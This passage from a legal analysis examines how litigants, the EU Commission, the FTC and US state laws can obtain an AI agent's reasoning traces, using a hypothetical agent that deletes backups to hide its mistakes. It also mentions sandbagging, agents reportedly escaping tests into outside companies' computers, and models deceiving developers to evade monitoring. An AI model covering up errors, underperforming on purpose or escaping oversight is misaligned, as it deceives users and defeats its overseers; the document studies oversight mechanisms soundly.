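> 1. Within 14 days, Larkfield will produce the complete trace in its original order, with the agent's instructions and the results of its tool calls. If any part is encrypted, Larkfield will have it decrypted.
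> 2. Larkfield may mark specific lines as trade secrets if it explains how a competitor could use each one. The broker's staff may read everything else.
> 3. The broker's outside lawyers and two named experts may read the marked lines. Neither expert may work for a company that competes with Larkfield.
> 4. The experts may search the text, take typed notes, consult each other and quote marked lines in reports filed under seal.
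> 5. Nobody may use the trace to train a model, or enter it into an AI tool whose provider may train on it or disclose it.
> 6. The parties may use the trace only for this lawsuit, but either may ask the judge for permission to give it to a regulator or a safety auditor.
> 7. The judge will decide the penalty for any breach.

The second term keeps Larkfield from imposing the strictest conditions on the whole file because a few lines are sensitive. Without the sixth term, the broker could learn that the agent deletes backups to hide its mistakes but have no clear way to share the evidence with anyone able to protect Larkfield's other customers.

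## Using European law to see how an AI system decided

If Larkfield sells its agent in the European Union, some outsiders can ask about the agent's reasoning without suing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand records from companies that develop general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks). A person affected by an automated decision can demand an explanation under data protection law. Neither route is likely to give the freight broker the trace, because the Commission must keep most of what it learns confidential and the data protection right does not extend to companies.

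### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The rules bind the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, so if Larkfield rents its model, the Commission would normally send its demands to the supplier.

The Commission would usually start with a request for information. Article 91 of the Act lets it ask for the technical documents that developers must write, and for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the developer complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information the Commission wants, the deadline, and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. The developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they say.

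If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission may request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint outside experts to test it. Before requesting access, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

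Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", so the Commission does not have to prove that the model was unsafe. Article 101 applies the 3% limit to these refusals too, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the limit for them at 1%. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93.

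Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 lets the Commission search a developer's offices, as it can in a cartel case. It has to rely on the developer to find and hand over the right records, and the AI Office has few people to check the answers. Christoph cites a report in which the policy group Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

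### The same access as the developer's staff

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, sets out the detailed rules for evaluations. Article 2 lets evaluators access source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while they use it. Their access may match "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", if that is appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

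Employee-level access matters because customers mostly see summaries of a model's reasoning, whereas some of the developer's staff can presumably read the raw traces. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, cites a 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model in which METR warned that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose. Uuk argues that nobody could have detected this without access to the model's internal reasoning. Access would make detection more likely but would not guarantee it.

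The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could record the evaluators' activity. Uuk supported this power because a developer that watched the tests could adapt the model to them. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, objected that developers need logs to protect their models and to comply with other laws. It proposed testing in a controlled environment with the logs left on. The final regulation keeps the power, but only "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

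CCIA Europe's security concern is reasonable, because the developer might have no record if someone copied the weights during an evaluation. The Commission could keep its own log of the evaluators' activity and withhold it from the developer until the tests are over, though the regulation doesn't require such a log. Evaluators should also save the traces from their tests as they go, since nobody else may have a copy if the developer's logging is switched off.

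### Whether these powers reach stored traces

Employee-level access should let evaluators read the traces from new tests they run. It is less clear whether they may open the stored trace of an incident from months earlier. Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". The regulation's wording on inspecting the system's state applies only "during interaction with the model", and its duty to provide access covers the necessary "elements" of the model. A stored trace is hard to describe as an element of the model because it is something the model produced.

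The Commission could reply that the traces are stored on the hosting infrastructure and that the developer's employees can open them. That reading of the regulation is plausible, but the regulation only sets out how to apply Article 92 and cannot extend it. A developer could challenge a demand for old traces on the ground that it goes beyond Article 92.

Article 91 is a better basis, because its phrase "any additional information" isn't limited to the model. The Commission would still have to connect the trace to one of the developer's duties. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, and must document and report serious incidents. If an agent broke into another company's computers, its trace would help show whether the developer reported the incident accurately. It would be harder to justify a demand for the trace of Larkfield's agent,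 because one broker's lost shipping records are not a systemic risk, though a pattern of deleted backups across thousands of customers might be.

The Commission should request the trace early, because Article 91 doesn't require a developer to preserve records before a request arrives, and the Act's logging duties don't yet apply. If it obtains the trace, it could use Article 92 to give the same model the same task. If the model repeatedly wrote about hiding its mistakes, that would cast doubt on a stored trace that didn't mention hiding them.

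### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission is already using the first of these powers. MLex (2026) reports that it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, its first regulatory step under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have attracted particular attention because their agents got into outside organisations' computers, including Hugging Face's, in summer 2026. Both companies had volunteered documents, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said its requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission also convened the Act's panel of scientific experts on 9 October to discuss loss of control and the monitorability of models.

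On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations (Cyprus News Agency, *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI*, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

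The companies may be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply to these incidents because they happened during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, also excludes models used for research or prototyping before then. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service when it escapes from a test. It also reports an unnamed Commission official's reply that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

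Scannell's reading fits the text better if the developer never released the model. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial, and an escape isn't one. The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty".

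The dispute may be avoidable if the developer later sells the model it was testing, or one built from it. The developer must then have assessed the product's risks, and an assessment that ignored an earlier escape would be hard to defend. The Commission could request the test traces to judge that assessment, even if the test itself broke no rule. This would not help with a model that never reaches the market.

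### Who can read what the developer hands over

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary", and must delete it once they no longer need it. A developer therefore can't refuse a valid request merely because the answer contains a trade secret. Margoni and King (2026) observe in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that the Act sends sensitive information to narrower audiences, who must keep it confidential. Because of the duty to delete, a litigant can't count on the Commission's copy of a trace surviving.

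Outside experts who evaluate a model have the same duty of secrecy, and must maintain security protocols and declare their interests. The Commission assesses their independence by considering any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. But a recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. Uuk points out that the European Medicines Agency excludes experts the drug industry has employed within the last three years.

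The weaker rule has a practical reason, since few people can evaluate the most capable models and many of them have worked for developers. Uuk accepts this and proposed treating past ties leniently until August 2028. The lack of any restriction on experts who take a job with the developer afterwards is harder to justify. Uuk had asked for a 12-month ban, because an expert who hopes to be hired has a reason to write a favourable report.

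Developers may object to an expert, which CCIA Europe had complained the draft did not allow. The Commission may dismiss the expert in response only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria.

If the Commission issues preliminary findings against a developer, the developer can ask to see the evidence. Its own staff receive the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's secrets blacked out. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, except for the authorities' internal and confidential papers. They may have to read it at the Commission's offices, and they must not tell the developer what it contains. An adviser who takes a job with the developer or one of its competitors at any point up to three years after the investigation must inform the Commission and give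 up access.

Suppose Hugging Face gave the Commission its server logs for a case against OpenAI. OpenAI's outside experts could read all of them, while its engineers might see only a redacted version. This protects Hugging Face, but an expert may find a command that only an OpenAI engineer could explain. The outside advisers would have one week to ask the Commission for a version they can show OpenAI. OpenAI would have at least 21 days to answer the findings, up from 14 in the draft described in CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

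When someone supplies documents to the Commission, it can require them to justify each claim of secrecy and provide a redacted version. If they don't, it may treat the information as not secret. It can even disclose a real secret where there is an overriding interest, after giving the owner a chance to object.

None of this gives the broker access to the file. Under the Act, only companies that build products on a model have the formal right to complain about its developer, so Larkfield might have that right but its customer doesn't. Even a complainant gets only a chance to comment before the Commission closes the case. Uuk asked for a duty to publish redacted summaries of evaluation results, but the final regulation doesn't include one.

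### Legal professional privilege and the red-team report

Unlike trade secrecy, legal professional privilege can keep a document from the Commission altogether. The EU's rules on privilege come from competition cases. In *AM & S Europe v Commission* (1982), the Commission was investigating a suspected zinc cartel, and a British company refused to hand over documents it said contained legal advice. The regulation that gave the Commission its powers didn't mention privilege, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, recognised it based on principles common to the member states' laws. The privilege protects written communications with an independent lawyer entitled to practise in a member state, if they were made for the client's defence.

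*Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010) concerned two emails between a manager and the company's in-house lawyer, which Commission officials copied during a 2003 search. The lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar and had to follow its ethical rules. The Court still refused to protect the emails, because a lawyer who depends on an employer for a salary and works closely with it is less independent than an outside lawyer.

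MLex's *No legal privilege protection for in-house lawyers* (2025) reports that the Commission still considered that ruling sound in November 2025. The statement came in a policy brief by competition officials, which doesn't necessarily represent the Commission's official position (HSF Kramer, 2025).

The protection has grown for outside lawyers. In *Orde van Vlaamse Balies* (2022), a case about tax reporting, the Court held that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects legal advice as well as work on a client's defence. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025) criticises the policy brief for not explaining how its narrower view fits with that ruling. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Legal professional privilege in EU competition law* (2025) concludes that the protection now covers all advice from outside lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

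It is not settled whether AI Act proceedings follow these cases. Articles 91 and 92 don't mention privilege, and neither does Regulation 2026/1755. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran says the position under the AI Act is unconfirmed and businesses should assume that in-house advice may be unprotected. Outside lawyers' advice is probably still protected, because the regulation in *AM & S* didn't mention privilege either and the Charter binds the Commission in every field. In-house lawyers' advice is less likely to be protected, because the Court's doubts in *Akzo Nobel* were about the employment relationship, which is the same whether the lawyer advises on cartels or AI.

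Privilege for Larkfield's red-team report (record 6) depends partly on where the outside law firm's lawyers are qualified. If they are qualified only in the United States, *AM & S* doesn't protect even their advice on the findings, which an American court would treat as privileged. If they are qualified in Europe, their advice is probably protected, but the testers' report is a separate document. In an earlier *Akzo Nobel* ruling, from 2007, a lower EU court accepted that papers prepared for a lawyer can be privileged, but only if the company drew them up exclusively to seek legal advice for its defence. Larkfield's engineers used the report to repair the agent, so Larkfield would find it very hard to show that seeking legal advice was the report's only purpose.

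Larkfield should therefore expect to produce the report if the Commission has the power to request it. The AI analysis of the incident (record 5) is well protected in an American lawsuit, but it would also be at risk here if the lawyer who requested it is a Larkfield employee.

### What a person affected by a decision can learn

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights that don't depend on the Commission. If a company makes a purely automated decision about someone that has legal or similarly serious effects, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

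An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it cited trade secrecy.

The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither would help her understand the result. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

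A company that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right and decides how much the person receives, which may be less than the authority or court has seen. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

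Suppose the broker also used Larkfield's agent to choose between self-employed drivers, and the agent rejected one with no human involved. The driver could ask the broker why. The broker might answer that two late deliveries in March had counted most, and that the agent would have accepted the application if there had been only one. If true, that explanation would probably satisfy the Court.

With a language model, it may be hard to show that such an answer is true, because neither a reasoning summary nor the model's later explanation is reliable evidence. The broker could rerun the application many times with one detail changed and count how often the result changes. This would give the driver a useful explanation, with figures to check against the facts of the application, without revealing the trace.

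The driver cannot use the right to an explanation to demand the whole trace, but might get parts of it through the GDPR's separate right to a copy of their personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. For the same reason, a line in a trace such as "this driver seems unreliable" is probably the driver's personal data. In *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), the Court held that a person can get extracts from documents, or even whole documents, if that is essential for exercising their data protection rights. The broker could object that the extract contains Larkfield's trade secrets, and the authority or court would then have to weigh the objection.

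The right to an explanation applies only when the decision is fully automated, which leaves a large gap. Employing someone to approve the agent's choices doesn't necessarily remove the right. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court treated a credit score as a decision in itself where a lender relied heavily on it. But the driver loses the right if the broker's manager seriously reconsiders each application. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation where a high-risk system, such as one for recruitment, contributes to a decision that a person makes. This will probably have little effect until the postponed rules for those systems start.

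The driver would normally make these requests to the broker, which decided to use the agent, but Larkfield or its model supplier may hold the only readable trace. A business that uses an agent to make decisions about people should therefore get a contractual right to the agent's traces before anyone complains.

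## Using American agencies and disclosure laws

American agencies rely on older powers to investigate businesses, because no federal statute gives them the European Commission's power to evaluate a general-purpose model. A few states have also begun to require AI developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. Neither route is likely to give the broker a copy of the trace, because agencies keep most of what they collect confidential and the state laws do not require developers to publish traces. But an agency can demand the trace without suing first, and it can use what it learns to protect Larkfield's other customers.

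### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If Larkfield advertised that its agent "never deletes a record without a backup", the FTC could investigate whether the claim misled customers, and the agent's traces and test results would help it decide. The broker can report Larkfield to the FTC but cannot force an investigation.

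The FTC's main tool at this stage is the civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena. It can require documents, written answers and testimony, and it must describe the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply. The company has 20 days to ask the FTC to limit or cancel the demand, unless the agency allows more time. If the FTC goes to court to enforce the demand, the court's review is narrow. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), it is enough that the agency has authority over the subject, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant.

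A company cannot refuse to give the FTC records because they contain trade secrets. Congress expected the FTC to receive secrets, so it restricted what the agency may do with them instead of letting companies withhold them. A company can withhold records protected by attorney-client privilege or as work product, but it must list them. Larkfield could therefore keep its lawyer's analysis of the incident (record 5) from the FTC, though volunteering it to seem cooperative can forfeit the privilege. Larkfield would have to hand over the trace (record 1) and the monitoring alerts (record 3), including the detection rules that it might be allowed to hide from the broker.

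On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, citing one unnamed source, that each demand runs to more than 50 pages. The demands cover documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. With these, the FTC could compare what each company told its customers with what its staff knew. Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson confirmed this in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, without naming them.

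The reported contents of the FTC's demands do not mention reasoning traces. A request for all documents about an incident would normally cover the trace of the agent involved, but companies often negotiate to narrow such requests, and a developer might offer its own incident review instead. The FTC would then have the company's account of the model's reasoning and no way to check it. If Anthropic or OpenAI formally asks the FTC to cancel its demand, outsiders may learn more, because the agency normally publishes those petitions.

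Companies may also have to report incidents to the federal government without waiting for a demand. According to Curi, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, announced in October that AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix the cause. It is unclear which statute would make this binding.

### What happens to records in an agency's files

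The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The FTC's statute also bars the agency from publishing them. Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but the FTC's statute exempts documents that companies produce under an investigative demand. If the FTC obtained Larkfield's trace through such a demand, a FOIA request for it by the broker or a journalist would fail. The FTC could still share the trace with other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential, or use it as evidence in court.

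Other agencies often depend on FOIA's exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount each shop received in food stamp payments. Lower courts had required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court rejected that test. Under the new test, as quoted in Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators*, information is confidential if its owner "customarily and actually" treats it as private and gives it to the government "under an assurance of privacy". The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary, so it is safer for a developer to ask for one in writing.

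The new test has already kept safety documents from the public. In *Flyers Rights v. FAA* (2023), a passengers' group requested documents about the government's decision to let Boeing's 737 MAX fly again after two fatal crashes. The group pointed to promises of transparency, but the federal appeals court in Washington held that such general promises do not remove a company's expectation of confidentiality. An AI developer that advertises its openness about safety could probably rely on the same ruling.

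Baker Botts point out that the Trade Secrets Act prohibits only disclosures "not authorized by law", so another law can authorise them. Federal pesticide law, for example, lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reveal some product formulas even when they are trade secrets. A future AI statute could do the same for test results or traces, subject to constitutional limits.

### What California and New York require

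California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

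New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is not yet in force. Lawmakers agreed to amend it to follow California's text more closely.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
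| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required |

SB 53 lets a developer redact what it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The developer must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The RAISE Act also exempts trade secrets from publication.

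California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights or by loss of control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone might not qualify. Larkfield's agent almost certainly wouldn't, even if Larkfield were large enough for the law to apply.

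Required reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Each must give the date of the incident, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to attach the trace, although the trace may be the best evidence of what happened when a model has deceived its developer. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, the office must also publish yearly summaries that do not identify the companies. New York's general public records law already exempts trade secrets and commercial information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position.

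Illinois may go further than either state on audits. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) describes draft bills in Illinois and Michigan that would have required developers to hire a "reputable third-party auditor" at least once a year. Illinois has since adopted a frontier AI law, SB 315, and developers there should check whether the final text requires an audit. New York City already requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, but these audits compare how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes, which doesn't require reading any reasoning.

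### The objection to broad redaction rights

The redaction rules let a developer comply fully while leaving out information the public needs. Hattingh imagines a company that invents an efficient safety test, which a rival could copy if it knew the basic idea. The company could lawfully redact the whole procedure, so readers could not judge whether the test was any good.

A developer might also redact something embarrassing that only arguably counts as a trade secret. Courts usually decide such claims only when someone sues, so an unchallenged redaction stands. Hattingh was writing about drafts of the bills, but SB 53 as enacted has the same weakness. California's attorney general can investigate a suspicious redaction, and the five-year rule preserves the missing text. But the law doesn't require routine checks of redactions, and the public has no procedure for challenging them.

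Hattingh proposes barring developers from using trade secrecy to redact information that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk. Under the proposal, the attorney general could also review each redaction and order a fuller version after hearing from the company. Similar rules exist in other industries. Federal law requires companies to justify secrecy claims about hazardous chemicals and lets members of the public petition for a review. Pennsylvania can require disclosure of some health and safety information about storage tanks even if it is a trade secret.

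Developers can reply that published details help attackers as well as readers. If a company publishes the exact questions it uses to test whether a model will help make a weapon, someone can reword a request to avoid them. If it publishes an alert threshold, an attacker can work out how much activity will go unnoticed. A rival could also copy a testing method without paying to develop it, and companies might then invest less in testing.

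Hattingh accepts the security argument and would keep separate redaction rights for public safety and national security. The worry about copying is weaker. Society benefits when rivals adopt a better safety test, though the company that paid for it may reasonably want compensation. Neither argument justifies withholding the text from an official who has a duty to keep it secret.

### When forced publication takes property

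The Constitution limits a state's power to order companies to publish their secrets. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the clause can apply to trade secrets, since publishing a secret destroys its value.

Monsanto had given the EPA test data to sell its pesticides. From 1972 to 1978, federal law guaranteed confidentiality for data the company marked as a trade secret. Congress then changed the law to let the EPA publish health and safety data. The Court held that publishing data submitted under the guarantee would be a taking, because Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy when it submitted the data. Data submitted after the change wasn't protected, because Monsanto knew the terms and chose to sell pesticides anyway.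 The Court didn't block publication even of the protected data, because Monsanto could sue the government for compensation.

The federal appeals court for New England gave companies more protection in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to submit the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish them if this could reduce risks to public health. Although the state had never promised secrecy, the court struck down the requirement, partly because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their recipes secret.

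These cases make early legislation important, because a developer that trains a model after a state has announced a disclosure rule will find it hard to claim that it expected secrecy. But Hattingh warns that laws with unlimited redaction rights may create the expectation of secrecy that *Monsanto* protects, making stricter rules harder to defend later. That risk seems real but modest, because *Monsanto* also suggests that a legislature can change the terms for future submissions. California could therefore probably narrow its redaction rights for models that developers have yet to train.

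The Supreme Court may soon clarify how much secrecy companies can expect. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report information about the prices of some drugs, and lets the state publish their trade secrets when it considers publication to be in the public interest. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the law by two votes to one. PhRMA (2026), the manufacturers' trade association, has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries have no protected expectation of secrecy. In June 2026 the Court asked for the federal government's views (Scherer, 2026, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*). Even if the Ninth Circuit's approach survives, it may help states less against AI developers, who can argue that their industry is not yet highly regulated.

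### *xAI v. Bonta*

The first major test of these rules in AI concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data they trained on. The summary must cover at least 12 topics, including the data's sources and approximate size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. The law covers models released since the start of 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets.

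Elon Musk's company xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It posted a limited summary the next day but argued that full compliance would reveal its trade secrets, that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that the law was too vague to follow. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the lawsuit.

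Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that he let the case continue because xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement. But he found that xAI was unlikely to win its property claim, because it had described its supposed trade secrets only in general terms in its complaint. He also rejected the vagueness claim for now, noting that xAI had used the word "dataset" in its complaint without apparent difficulty.

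xAI might do better with more specific evidence, but Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a summary would reveal much. If xAI has invented an unusually efficient way to filter data, it can say that it filters its data without explaining how. The company's best argument concerns older models. California can say that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, but xAI can't go back and decide not to release a model in 2023.

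The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare products. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, but to get an injunction xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

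xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. It wants strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports California, compares the summaries to an ingredient label and asks for the lenient test that courts apply to factual, uncontroversial statements about products. The brief points out that the law doesn't ask for datasets, algorithms or source code. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, xAI asked the court on 18 November to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had not ruled by 28 November.

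xAI's lawsuit against California could affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers who support California expect the state to win, but fear that a broad free speech ruling for xAI would endanger almost any disclosure law. A ruling on trade secrets would probably do less damage to the other AI laws, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers redact trade secrets.

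A law requiring developers to publish reasoning traces would be much harder to defend than AB 2013. Publishing millions of traces would give rivals the bulk collection they need for distillation. Many traces also contain users' private information, which is another reason for the state to collect them in confidence.

### Showing records to an inspector in confidence

A state can avoid most of these problems by requiring developers to show their records to an inspector who must keep them secret. The records then keep their commercial value, so a developer would struggle to argue that the state has taken its property. Hattingh, who generally favours disclosure, concedes that confidential disclosure to regulators might serve some of the public interest behind AB 2013.

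The free speech objection is also weaker. Bernal distinguished laws that make a company speak directly to the public from laws that make it report to the government. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit applied only intermediate scrutiny to a reporting requirement, although the manufacturers are asking the Supreme Court to review that too.

Confidential inspection requires the public to trust an inspector whose evidence it cannot see, and an agency with too few experts may miss what independent researchers would have found. A sensible law could let inspectors read the full traces in confidence but require them to publish their conclusions.

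The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, still applies to inspections. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand. It held that a hotel must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before it can be punished for refusing. A law on AI inspections should therefore give developers a quick way to challenge a demand and require them to preserve the records in the meantime.

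Trading firms defeated a proposal for routine inspection of their source code. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, proposed a rule called Regulation AT. Firms that traded by algorithm would have had to keep their source code in a repository and make it available to the CFTC and the Justice Department without a subpoena. Firms objected that the code was among their most valuable secrets and that hackers might steal it from the government. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, also argued that without a subpoena, owners would lose their chance to contest a demand.

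In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise under which its staff would need either a subpoena or the commissioners' approval to see the code. Opponents were not satisfied, and the agency withdrew the whole proposal in 2020. No court ruled on the proposal, so its withdrawal shows the strength of the political opposition but does not establish that routine access is unlawful. The CFTC kept its power to subpoena source code in an investigation.

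A proposal for inspecting AI records could avoid some of this opposition. Inspectors could read traces on the developer's premises, so the government would not accumulate secrets that hackers could steal. They could also limit each visit to a particular incident or a random sample. A trace from one failed job reveals far less than a trading strategy's complete code, but a standing right to read every trace would meet much the same objections as Regulation AT.

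### Trade agreements and source code

Trade agreements can also restrict what governments demand from foreign software companies. Under the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), a member country generally cannot require access to another member's companies' source code, or to the algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. The clause is meant to stop governments from passing foreign companies' technology to local competitors.

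In *Trade Pacts Should Not Have Special Secrecy Guarantees for Source Code*, Rangel and Wallach (2024) argue that source-code secrecy clauses in trade agreements prevent regulators from checking software before it causes harm. They compare this to approving a medicine without seeing its formula or test data. They also consider the clauses unnecessary because World Trade Organization rules already require governments to protect trade secrets. By their count, only 12 of 181 agreements with digital trade terms contained one.

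Rangel and Wallach describe the USMCA's exception as extremely narrow, covering only specific investigations, enforcement actions and court proceedings. The text is somewhat broader, because it also lists a specific "inspection" or "examination", provided the authority protects the code from unauthorised disclosure. A Canadian regulator could therefore probably examine an American developer's code after an incident. A rule requiring every developer to deposit its code before selling in Canada would be harder to defend.

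The United States has since moved away from these clauses in wider negotiations, though the one in the USMCA did not change. The Trump administration proposed such a clause at the WTO in 2019, but the Biden administration withdrew American support in October 2023, and the text that negotiators settled on in 2024 left source code out.

These clauses are a poor reason to refuse access to a reasoning trace. They protect foreign companies, so an American developer cannot use the USMCA against an American agency. A trace is also text that a model produces while it runs, not source code or an algorithm expressed in source code. A developer would have a better argument if a foreign government demanded the software that trains or runs the model as a condition of sale.

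## Giving an outside auditor access by contract

Most outside safety testing of AI models depends on the developer's consent rather than on a court or an agency. Suppose Larkfield offers to let an independent auditor find out why the agent deleted the backup, in order to reassure its other customers. Its lawyers may fear that the broker could then demand everything the auditor sees, but that fear is justified for only a few of Larkfield's records.

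### Whether showing a record to an auditor waives its protection

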